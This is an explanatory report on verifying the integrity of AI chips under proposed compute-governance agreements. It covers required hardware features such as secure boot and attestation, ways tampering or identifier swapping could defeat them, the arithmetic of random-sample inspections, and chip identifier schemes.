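# Integrity of AI chips: unique identifiers, required design features and the detection of tampering

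## What it means for an AI chip to keep its required features

AI chips are specialised processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and a handful of firms make nearly all of the advanced ones. Because of this concentration, researchers have proposed rules on AI that would be enforced through the chips, such as a cap on the computation used to train a single model. Many of these rules depend on features of the chip, such as a lock that lets it run only approved software or a record of the work it has done. A chip has integrity if it has every feature a rule requires and none has been disabled or altered. Whoever checks this must also confirm that the chip being examined is the one in the records, so the rules usually call for a unique identifier, which can be anything from a printed serial number to a secret key inside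 the silicon.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) used a hypothetical agreement to test whether methods from nuclear treaties could enforce rules of this sort. Baker meant the agreement as a demonstration, not a policy recommendation. States would have to ensure that cutting-edge AI chips in their territory "continually have certain design (and/or assembly) features, including a unique identifier", and report each chip's existence, location, specifications and identifier to an international organisation. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in production sites, data centres, storage or destruction facilities, or in time-limited transit between them.

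Baker defines a chip's integrity as having whichever hardware features the agreement requires, or "having been designed appropriately and not tampered with". An untampered chip can therefore lack integrity if its designer left out a required feature or built it badly. The chip must also have the features "continually", so a feature that works on the day of an inspection but is off for the rest of the year breaches the obligation. Baker's inspectors would look for the possession of many chips without the features, rather than for every such chip, so a random sample can be enough.

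In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) calls the party that checks compliance the Verifier and the party being checked the Prover. The Verifier may be a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival state, and the Prover may be a company or a government. Shavit assumes that the Prover would gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant.

### The parts of a chip and the features they can hold

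The word "chip" covers several nested objects, the innermost of which is the die, the piece of silicon with the computing circuits. The die of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 billion transistors. The die also has fuses, microscopic one-way switches in which the manufacturer can permanently store a number or a key, and boot memory, which holds the first instructions that run when power comes on. Manufacturers often write boot memory during production in a form that no later update can change, so any error in it is permanent. The boot instructions load the firmware, the low-level software that manages the chip. Firmware runs on small control processors, and Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of them on each chip (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

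The package joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while the chip works on them. The package sits on a board with power circuits and connectors. The board goes into a server with ordinary processors, network cards and a controller that monitors the hardware. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, each tray has four AI chips, two ordinary processors and four network cards, and the rack links 72 AI chips. A rule about chips may therefore apply in practice to packages, boards or entire racks.

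| Level | Required features that could sit there |
|---|---|
| Die | Secure boot; a signing key; a counter of operations; a limit on links to other chips |
| Firmware | A usage log; a check for a valid licence; the software side of attestation |
| Package | A tamper sensor close to the silicon; a surface pattern that serves as a fingerprint |
| Board | A separate security processor; a seal over the components |
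| Server or rack | A sealed enclosure; a network card that observes traffic between chips; a power meter |

Most of the other features depend on secure boot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines its aim as guaranteeing that a chip will run only with approved system software. Before the firmware runs, the boot code checks that it has a valid digital signature from the approving party, normally the chip's vendor. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip does not start. Some chips add rollback protection, which rejects any firmware with a version number below the minimum stored in secure memory, so that an owner cannot return to a release with a known flaw.

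Attestation makes the result of that check available to outsiders. During start-up, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. The Verifier compares the fingerprint with a reference value for the approved firmware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, includes attestation for AI chips so that a remote party can confirm a chip's identity and configuration without trusting the server around it. Attestation depends on the security of this key, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts a key as secure if the Prover cannot read or overwrite it without leaving evidence.

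The usage log in Shavit's design depends on other features of the chip. Firmware freezes the chip at random moments, computes a fingerprint of the weights then in memory, and saves it for an inspector to find later, for instance in storage that only the firmware can write to. A Prover who can load different firmware can skip the log altogether, so the log depends on secure boot, which in turn requires sound boot memory and an honest signing authority.

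A limit on links between chips would be meant to stop an owner from joining permitted chips into a forbidden cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal to keep traffic outside a pre-authorised group of chips below one gigabyte per second, and rates the on-chip version as speculative.

A feature's location affects how soon it can be introduced and how easily someone can remove it. Petrie and Aarne favour putting features on the die for security, since signals that never leave the silicon are hard to interfere with. They roughly estimate that it would take one to four years to get a change into all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced work. A component added after manufacture could come sooner, but an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip. Firmware is the quickest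 to introduce, but it inherits any weaknesses in the existing hardware.

### How integrity fails

A chip may never have had the required feature, as is common with older chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security hardware. A designer or factory can also deliberately omit a circuit from part of a production run, or add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuits that defeats the feature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of a decoy, a security circuit that is present on the die but does not control anything.

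A required feature can also be intact but switched off. Hardware often comes with an option to disable secure boot, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats using that option as tampering, even though the silicon is unchanged. It is harder to detect a Prover who runs unapproved firmware for months and restores the approved version before an inspector arrives. Possible safeguards include a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, attestation requests at random times, and electricity meters outside the chip.

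In attestation, the first firmware to run also measures itself, so malicious firmware could report a clean result. To rule that out, a Verifier might have to take a sample chip apart and scan the memory that stores the code, ideally only the part used in the first stage of start-up.

An attacker with physical access to a chip can alter its circuits, or disturb it during start-up so that a signature check passes when it should fail. Shavit accepts that unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation and its enforcement of signed firmware. The proposal therefore relies on later inspection. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially with tamper-evident packaging, though this is a prediction rather than a measured detection rate.

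Someone can also tamper with the identifier. Removing it leaves a chip that matches no record and looks suspicious to anyone who finds it. Copying it is worse for the Verifier, because one compliant chip can then stand in for several others. Moving an identifier from a compliant chip to an altered one has much the same effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary. It suggests using a private key or a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations give each one its own measurable response.

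Finally, a dummy can replace a genuine chip. In March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that non-working replica servers were kept in warehouses for inspectors to see after the real ones had gone to China (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Fortune (2026) puts the alleged number of replicas in the thousands. Before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, two brokers allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. The stickers identified the servers and their boxes, so checking only the stickers would not detect that the chips were gone.

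### From factory to destruction

The ways a chip can fail to keep its required features depend on where it is and who holds it. During fabrication, a change to the layout reaches every chip from that production run, and a leaked key would let another device pass for the genuine chip without anyone touching the genuine chip. During packaging, someone could leave out a component or divert some of the dies before the component is attached. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few firms are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. They conclude that every new chip could be tracked under an agreement, from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Because production is so concentrated, a single compromised site could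 also affect a very large share of the world's chips.

While chips are in transit, the obvious risks are that someone substitutes other chips or moves labels from one chip to another. A Prover with a workshop could also alter chips on the way, so Baker would put cameras on shipments as well as in buildings. The defence against gaps at this stage is a chain of custody, which documents who held the chips and where at each step, together with a chip registry that records each chip's identifier, owner and location.

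Operation is the longest stage and the one most exposed to tampering. The Prover controls the building, power supply, network and staff, and has years to work on the firmware or hardware. Repairs make the Verifier's task harder. Petrie and Aarne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with confirmed hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians in such a data center constantly open servers and replace boards. If every repair breaks a seal, a break caused by tampering can go unnoticed among the routine ones, and an identifier attached to a board is lost when the board is replaced. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that enclosures never be opened once closed, and suggest putting spare chips inside so that the rest can keep running after a few fail.

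Someone who buys a used chip may have altered nothing and may not know what an earlier owner did to it. A chip can also drop out of the registry through resale. When Shavit's inspectors compare a sampled chip's serial number with the one they asked for, they are also checking that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip.

A chip recorded as scrap can instead be sold on the black market, or its identifier can be reused on another chip. To prevent this, Baker proposes having inspectors attend the destruction and unattended cameras record it, or storing the chips until they are unusable or obsolete before anyone melts them.

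### Leaving evidence and responding to interference

Interfering with a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspection can find. An altered chip keeps running, so the interference goes unnoticed until somebody inspects it. Without inspections, tamper-evidence deters nobody, and predictable inspections are not much better, since the Prover can hide the altered chips that day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore calls for random inspections wherever chips are only tamper-evident. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says tamper-evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

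A tamper-responding device detects interference and responds by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Many policy papers call this tamper-proof, which overstates what the technology has been shown to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an attempt to breach the enclosure wipes the private key the chip uses to sign its claims. Optionally, the attempt also blows many tiny fuses so that the chip never works again. This option matters because a chip that has lost only its key may still compute. It can no longer produce a valid attestation, but that is enough only if a missing attestation leads someone to investigate.

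Tamper response has drawbacks. The sensors need power even when the server has none, which generally means a battery, and a false alarm can destroy an expensive chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the enclosure also has to let out far more heat than traditional computing hardware produces. Someone still has to check that the sensors are there and work, so CNAS seems right to expect only that full tamper-proofing will make inspections "less necessary".

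### Three levels of adversary

Ansari argues that protection against tampering should be judged against a particular attacker, rather than treated as a yes-or-no property. The lowest-level attacker is the commercial smuggler, who wants working chips in a place where they are forbidden and doesn't want to open them. This attacker is likely to use dummies, false labels and false paperwork. A company trying to dodge a domestic rule is at about the same level, and Ansari expects it to look for weak firmware or restructure its work before it tries anything physical. Existing features such as signed firmware and secure boot can in principle stop much of that. Involving more people also makes evasion riskier, since any of them may talk. But Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's deception over emissions tests.

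A skilled criminal group can buy equipment to attack the hardware, by inferring a key from a chip's power use or disturbing the chip at a critical moment. It can also work where the police leave it alone. Ansari describes attacks at this level as selective rather than industrial, meaning that a group may defeat some chips but be unable to process a data centre's worth.

A state has semiconductor laboratories and, in Petrie and Aarne's estimate, potentially hundreds of specialists for a covert effort, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is a state that controls or can pressure the chip's designer, because one change to the design then affects the whole production run at almost no extra cost. The designer may also have the authority to sign firmware, and Shavit concedes that a chipmaker and a Prover could together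 create firmware with a backdoor that disables the log. The Verifier therefore has to establish both that the chip matches its design and that the design itself has no backdoors.

States also differ from the others in that they can stop hiding their tampering. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and a government that leaves an agreement immediately moves from the covert setting to the open one, where it no longer worries about leaving traces on its chips. A tamper response might still stop it from using the hardware, but by then it already has the chips and can put thousands of experts to work on defeating the response.

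## How inspections would work and how many chips they must examine

A rule on chip features would cover millions of chips, far too many to examine individually. Baker and Shavit both propose that the Verifier examine a random sample. Neither scheme has been implemented, so the case for them rests on their design and the arithmetic of sampling.

### What the inspectors would do

Baker's scheme starts from the chip registry. The Verifier must then establish that no large number of chips is in use at undeclared locations, and that few of the chips at declared locations lack the required features. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses "completeness" for whether the Verifier knows about every chip and "correctness" for whether owners use the known chips as declared. A sample drawn from the registry can only test correctness, because a chip missing from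 the registry cannot be selected. Baker adds that the limit for each problem must be lower than the overall limit, because a Prover could combine the two. If 10,000 rogue chips are enough for a serious violation, a Prover could hide 5,000 and tamper with another 5,000.

In what Baker calls a "tampering detection inspection", inspectors would arrive at a data centre or storage site at a random time and at short notice. They would name a random sample of chips by identifier, the operator would give them access to those chips, and they would check each one for tampering. Some inspections would take place soon after the chips are made.

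On the same visit, inspectors could confirm that the requested chips are there, count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers of some that they pick themselves. They would also watch the exits to stop operators from carrying unreported chips out of a room before it is searched. A storage site could claim that a requested chip had just been shipped, so Baker would make sites hold each chip for a minimum period. Cameras would run between visits, and inspectors would have broad authority to interview staff and collect tips.

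Shavit divides the examination of a single chip into three steps:

1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one the Verifier asked for. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both physically and electronically.
2. The inspector reads the usage log, so that the Verifier can compare it with the training runs the Prover has reported.
3. The inspector checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism or with the hardware that authenticates the firmware.

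The inspector can travel to the chip, which makes sense if one building has several of the sampled chips. Alternatively, the Prover can send the chip to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. Shavit expects security-conscious Provers to prefer sending chips out, because it keeps inspectors out of their data centres.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a similar procedure for American export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces those controls, would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry. The owners would then have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from a country where it should not be. The burden on owners looks light, since data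 centres already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. However, inspectors at an embassy couldn't tell from a chip how its owner had connected it, so a rule that limits links between chips or requires a sealed rack would still need a site visit.

Inspections depend on an accurate list of chips and their owners. Shavit proposes a chip-owner directory that begins at the factory, and notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with fine enough features. Monitors would count the chips made at those plants. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing before delivery, and owners would later have to report resales and damage. Random inspections would also test the directory's accuracy, and an investigation would follow if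 one owner lost a large number of chips. Ansari rates this kind of registry as feasible in the near term.

### Deriving the sample size

Suppose the Verifier oversees N chips and the Prover has tampered with M of them. An inspector who picks one chip at random picks a tampered one with probability M/N. Examining a tampered chip reveals the tampering with probability s, the test sensitivity. A single examination therefore detects the Prover's tampering with probability sM/N and misses it with probability 1 − sM/N.

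If the inspector makes n independent picks, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − sM/N)ⁿ. A Verifier who wants to detect the tampering with probability p needs this to be no larger than 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of chips to examine:

**n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − sM/N)**

When tampered chips are a small share of the total, inspectors must examine about 2.3 × N/(sM) chips for a 90% chance of detection and 4.6 × N/(sM) for 99%. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% therefore only doubles the sample. The sample also doubles if the total number of chips doubles or the test sensitivity halves. Baker's formula is the special case in which s equals 1, so that inspectors recognise every tampered chip they examine.

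If 10,000 of 10 million chips have been tampered with, the Verifier has to examine about 2,300 chips for a 90% chance of detection, assuming the test never misses. The number rises to about 4,600 if the test misses half of the tampered chips and 23,000 if it misses nine in ten. A total of 10 million chips is realistic. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations outside China by October 2025.

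The derivation allows an inspector to pick the same chip twice, which a real inspector would avoid. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact expression for a sample without repeats. In this section's notation, and with a perfect test, the probability of selecting at least one bad chip is 1 − C(N − M, n)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips from N. The two versions agree closely in the example above but diverge when very few chips are bad. To have a 90% chance of finding a single tampered chip among 10 million, the Verifier would have to examine 9 million, whereas the simpler formula gives an impossible 23 million.

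The same paper shows that the chance of detecting cheating by sampling depends on its scale. An audit of 10% of the items has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one. Sampling therefore suits Baker's aim of finding large numbers of non-compliant chips, but would not suit a rule that a few dozen altered chips could defeat.

### False alarms and destroyed chips

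A test can also flag a chip that nobody has tampered with. The table shows what happens in the example if the test flags 1% of such chips, and the cost if the examination destroys every chip examined, as delayering would.

| Test sensitivity | Chips examined | False alarms at 1% | Cost at $30,000 a chip | Cost at $55,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 23 | $69 million | $127 million |
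| 0.5 | 4,600 | 46 | $138 million | $253 million |
| 0.1 | 23,000 | 230 | $690 million | $1.27 billion |

In each row, the inspectors can expect to flag only about 2.3 chips that have been tampered with. False alarms therefore outnumber true ones by ten to one with a perfectly sensitive test and by a hundred to one with the weakest. A compliant Prover would face almost as many alarms as a cheating one. The Verifier could not infer cheating from the total either, because a count of 23 would vary by about five in either direction by chance alone. An alarm can only justify a closer look, and the agreement would have to define in advance what that involves.

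A price of $30,000 is roughly right for older chips. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for Nvidia's GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 for each of the newer Rubin chips. At that price, the 10 million chips would be worth $550 billion, and even destroying 2,300 of them would cost about 0.02% of the stock's value. Inspectors may also be unable to take one chip without the others on its board.

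Examining the chips in two stages would be far cheaper. Inspectors could first apply a test that leaves the chips working, then use a destructive test only on the chips it flags. If the first test had a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would examine 4,600 chips and destroy about 48, at a cost of $2.7 million. The destructive test would have to confirm tampering reliably, because any miss would lower the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

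### Published estimates of the workload

Baker's estimate assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far more than were in production in 2023. It also assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Baker compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. The agency verifies about 25,000 seals a year and, on Baker's rough assumptions, examines another 140,000 items in physical inventories.

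Baker's formula has no term for missed tampering. If inspection detected only half of the tampered chips examined (a sensitivity of 0.5), the number of chips to inspect would double to between 116,000 and 1.16 million. At a sensitivity of 0.1, it would be between 580,000 and 5.8 million.

Baker also estimates the cost of interruptions. If examining one chip put 100 chips out of use for a day each year, and AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy, inspections would cost about 0.006% of gross world product, compared with about 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker calls all these calculations extremely rough. The assumption about the economy is deliberately pessimistic, but how long chips would be out of use depends on what the examination involves.

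Shavit's formula has a different purpose. It gives the sample needed to find a chip whose log contains evidence of a forbidden training run. With n again as the number of chips examined in each monitoring period, it reads:

**n ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T**

Here H is the amount of computation that makes a run reportable, a is the amount one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the Prover owns. H/aT is therefore the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and H/aTC corresponds to M/N in the sampling rule above. Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the probability that a chip has logged at least one snapshot during the period. The final factor, Tₘ/T, accounts for the several rounds of sampling that take place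 during a long run.

The snapshot term takes the place of test sensitivity. It is the chance that an untampered log contains evidence, and it comes to 95% with Shavit's values of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day monitoring period. If the Prover has disabled the log, detection depends instead on the Verifier recognising the tampering, and the sensitivity of that step, Shavit's third, is unknown. A Prover can choose whichever route is less likely to be noticed, so the scheme's sensitivity is at most 95%.

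Snapshots from early in a run can't show a violation, because the Prover might have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold. A Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. The chips are harder to find in any one round, but there are more rounds, and Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5%.

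The estimate of 232 inspectors comes from applying this formula to the whole world. Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. The Verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. This takes about 232,000 examinations a year, and Shavit assumes one inspector could do at least 1,000 of them. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

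The sample is about a hundred times larger than in the worked example because the violation is about a hundred times smaller. Roughly 105 of these chips could finish such a run in a year. Larger runs are much easier to catch. For a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations on a stock of 10 million H100s, Shavit's figure is 6,020 examinations a year.

An inspector who examines 1,000 chips a year gets through about four per working day. That seems plausible for reading a serial number, copying a log and looking over the package, especially at a central site. If a proper search for tampering took an inspector a week per chip, the same programme would need more than 4,600 inspectors.

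Estimates of the number of inspections needed to detect smuggling are lower because the inspector's task is easier. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling thousands of chips for a large project. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would detect the diversion of any given chip within six months with 95% probability, provided that inspectors visited larger sites more often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or around $3,000 each.

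In these estimates, an inspection is a visit to a site, where inspectors can discover that hundreds of chips are missing by counting the servers. A count won't detect tampering, because a tampered chip is still in its place, so the low figures for diversion don't apply to tampering. Even those figures exceed the number of inspections governments now make. Grunewald reports that BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls, and probably very few routine ones on AI chips.

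### The missing account of the examination

Any estimate of how many chips inspectors must check for tampering depends on how likely the test is to detect a tampered chip, and neither Baker nor Shavit describes the test in enough detail to calculate that likelihood. Baker says only that inspectors would verify that the chips "have not been tampered with", and Shavit relies on the expectation that a physical attack will leave damage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is more specific and recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray imaging, materials analysis and electrical tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have inspectors evaluate the design and then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing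 a scanned layout with its design code among the unsolved research problems.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent from one tampered chip to the next. In practice a Prover would probably use the same alteration on every chip it tampered with, so the test would detect either all the tampered chips in the sample or none of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test can detect the Prover's chosen alteration. The average sensitivity is then 0.5, and the formula gives a sample of 4,600 chips for a 90% chance of detection. The real chance is just under 50%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50%.

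It would therefore be better to use several different tests on a modest sample than one test on a very large one. The Verifier could also keep some of its methods secret. Shavit suggests this for checking training records, where the Prover must commit to its account without knowing which tests will follow, and the same reasoning applies to hardware.

### Tampering that can be undone

If a Prover cuts a connection or swaps a component, inspectors can find the evidence at any later inspection, so the probability of detection grows over time. In the worked example, a Verifier with a perfect test who examined only about 690 chips a year would have a 50% chance of finding the tampering in any one year, and a 97% chance within five years. Repeated inspection is useful against a Prover who wants to keep altered chips running for a long time, but not against one who needs them for only a few months.

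Firmware is different because the Prover can restore the approved version before the inspector sees the chip. If inspectors arrive without warning and read the firmware at once, their chance of catching the change is at most the share of time that the Prover runs the altered version. With a day's notice, that chance may fall almost to zero, and if it is zero, no sample is large enough. Repeated inspections don't help either, since the Prover can restore the firmware each time. The return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose would give an owner 24 to 48 hours, which is little time to smuggle a chip back across a border but plenty to reinstall firmware.

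Shavit notes a version of this problem in a footnote. A Prover might put off installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, so chips may have to attest remotely, well before then, that they have been updated. More generally, the Verifier needs some way to ensure that temporary changes leave a lasting record.

The usage log could help inspectors check whether a chip ran the approved firmware. A chip that logs a snapshot every ten days on average has a 5% chance of logging nothing in 30 days of operation, but only about a 0.01% chance in 90 days. A three-month gap would therefore be strong evidence that the approved firmware was not running, provided that the chip was on at the time. However, if the log is stored on the chip, a Prover who controls the firmware might be able to fill the gap with false entries. As an alternative, Shavit suggests that the chip send each signed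 entry to a server that the Verifier trusts and stop working until the server replies. The Prover would then have to send any false entries at the right times, before knowing which chips the inspectors would choose.

### Where the tampered chips are

A Prover might alter all 10,000 chips in a single building. This would greatly affect the chance of detection if inspectors chose a few sites and then sampled chips within them, but not if the Verifier drew chips at random from the whole registry, since every chip would then be equally likely to be drawn.

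Suppose that the 10 million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and that every chip at one of those sites has been tampered with. Inspectors who visit 100 sites and check 23 chips at each will examine the 2,300 chips the formula requires, but they have only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the tampered chips. Drawing 2,300 chips at random from the full list would require visits to about 900 sites, even though the sample is only 0.023% of the chips.

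In this case the number of visits limits the Verifier, since one chip from the guilty site would be enough with a perfect test. Making that many visits is feasible, as Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide and the IAEA carries out around 2,900 field inspections a year. Shipping sampled chips to a neutral site would avoid most of the travel but give the Prover more warning.

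Inspections would be harder if they had to cover small data centres too. This would be necessary if developers could train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, a pessimistic assumption that Harack, Trager and colleagues make in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Parshall examines sites of as few as 16 chips and finds that in many scenarios the search for hidden ones would take about 30,000 inspections, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency makes each year. This figure does not include checking declared chips for tampering.

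A Verifier could also favour the sites where tampering would be most useful, such as large clusters with fast connections. But a Prover who knew the pattern would put the altered chips elsewhere, so the Verifier would still need to give every site some chance of inspection.

### Who chooses the chip

Random sampling works only if the inspector examines the chip that the Verifier selected. The Verifier sends a chip's identifying number, and the Prover usually fetches the chip. If the Prover can move that number to another chip, it can present a sound chip every time. Even if only nine out of ten swaps succeed, a test's sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the sample required in the worked example rises from 4,600 chips to about 46,000.

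Avellar and Grunewald therefore regard a serial-number check as only a screening step. Attestation from the powered-on chip would be stronger confirmation if the chip's key is secure. Sending an inspector into the server room to pull out the chip also gives the Prover less opportunity to cheat, though the Prover could have switched the labels long before.

A Prover could also fail to produce an altered chip when inspectors ask for it, and claim that it broke. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* notes that, in data audits, the probability of selecting a bad item equals the probability of detecting it only if reviewers recognise the defect or treat a missing item as a failure. With chips, the excuse may well be true. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, owners of 10 million chips would take about 45,000 out of service annually, more than four times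 the number of tampered chips in the example. The obvious remedy is to make owners keep failed chips for a time so that inspectors can include them in the draw.

### Baker's three layers of defence

Baker's scheme supplements inspections of sampled chips with video surveillance and human sources, which gives it "3 layers of defense" against tampering at declared locations. Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, because all the layers have a significant chance of detecting a violation and some appear able to reach at least 90%. For tampering, Baker gives that rating only to the inspections, combined with the measures that keep chips from leaving declared sites.

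If the layers were independent, they would add up quickly. Inspections with a 90% chance of detection, backed by cameras and informants with a 50% chance each, would miss a violation only 2.5% of the time. But the 90% for inspections assumes a perfect test, and the other layers don't cover every kind of tampering:

| Kind of tampering | Inspection of a sample | Cameras | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|
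| Physical alteration in a data centre | Useful if the test can recognise it | Useful, though it may look like a repair | Useful |
| Firmware changed and later restored | Weak if there is any notice | Little use, since nobody need touch the chip | Useful |
| Feature sabotaged in the design | No use if the reference design has the same flaw | No use in data centres | Useful if the designer's staff can talk |

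Baker's count is therefore reasonable for physical tampering with chips already in use, as long as inspectors have an effective test for it. The Verifier may have little besides the human sources to detect a temporary firmware change or a compromised design. How much those sources can contribute depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Baker's later work is more cautious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, written in 2025 with four co-authors, describes six layers for checking how AI chips are used. Security features built into the chips are only one of these. Two others use devices outside the chip to intercept network traffic or measure signals such as power use. The remaining three, which rely on personnel, are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, the technical layers will probably be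 open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress, and the effectiveness of all three personnel layers is unclear.

The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that reasonable assurance would probably require some mixture of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors on site. Devices outside the chip would be a valuable addition to Baker's original three layers, because they keep recording while unapproved firmware is running. They would also have to resist tampering, but the Verifier could supply them itself and would need far fewer of them than there are chips.

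## Experiments on unique identifiers

The table lists the identifiers that could confirm that inspectors have the chip they asked for, roughly in order of how hard they are to remove, copy or transfer.

| Identifier | What it belongs to | How a Prover could cheat | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Server, board or box | Move it to another unit, or print a copy | Lost with the labelled part |
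| Laser mark | Package, or the surface of the die | Remove it, or engrave a copy | Stays with the marked part |
| Number burned into fuses | Die | Make another device report the same number | Stays with the die |
| Secret key with a manufacturer's certificate | Die, or a security processor on the board | Extract the key and use it elsewhere | Stays with whichever part holds the key |
| PUF | Usually the die | Learn the responses and imitate them | Stays with the die |
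| Measured timing or power behaviour | Die, sometimes with its memory | Imitate the measurement, or pass it to another chip | Stays with the die, but can shift after a restart or software update |

The order is least certain at the bottom. Nobody can move manufacturing variations from one chip to another, but a Prover only needs to imitate their effects, and researchers have tested such imitation far less for processor behaviour than for PUFs.

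If a technician replaces a whole board, the new die has a new identity and the registry has to retire the old one. If the technician moves a working package to a new board, the die keeps its identity, but that identity gives no information about the new board. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a partial remedy called component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in an unfamiliar combination. Someone would then have to authorise the new pairing for each legitimate repair.

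### Serial numbers

In Shavit's proposal, inspectors would identify a chip by its burned-in serial number, which is permanent but not secret. Anyone who has read the number can engrave it on another package, and a chip with altered firmware may report whatever number its owner chooses. These weaknesses support the warning about basic serial numbers in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Counterfeiters already copy both serial numbers and packaging, according to a talk summarised in *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), an article from the semiconductor trade association SEMI.

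However, Shavit's proposal supports the serial number with a later search for tampering. If that search shows that the hardware that authenticates the firmware is sound, the chip should report its true number, but the identity check then depends on a tampering check of unknown sensitivity. Shavit also assumes that the chips can sign messages, so the inspector could ask for a signature as well and use the serial number only to find the right record. This would bring the proposal close to the recommendation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which rates identity based on a private key or PUF as highly feasible within one to three years. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but it is unclear how well these versions would resist an adversary.

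Better marking would help with honest errors and with unpowered chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions engraving a unique identifier on each chip during wafer fabrication, but lists hard-to-fake identifiers as an unsolved problem.

### A challenge and a signed response

A signature can prove that a device holds a secret without revealing it. The chip holds a private key, and anyone may know the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. An identity check would go as follows:

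1. In the factory, the chip generates a pair of keys or receives one. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to the chip's serial number.
2. At the inspection, the Verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature and the certificate.
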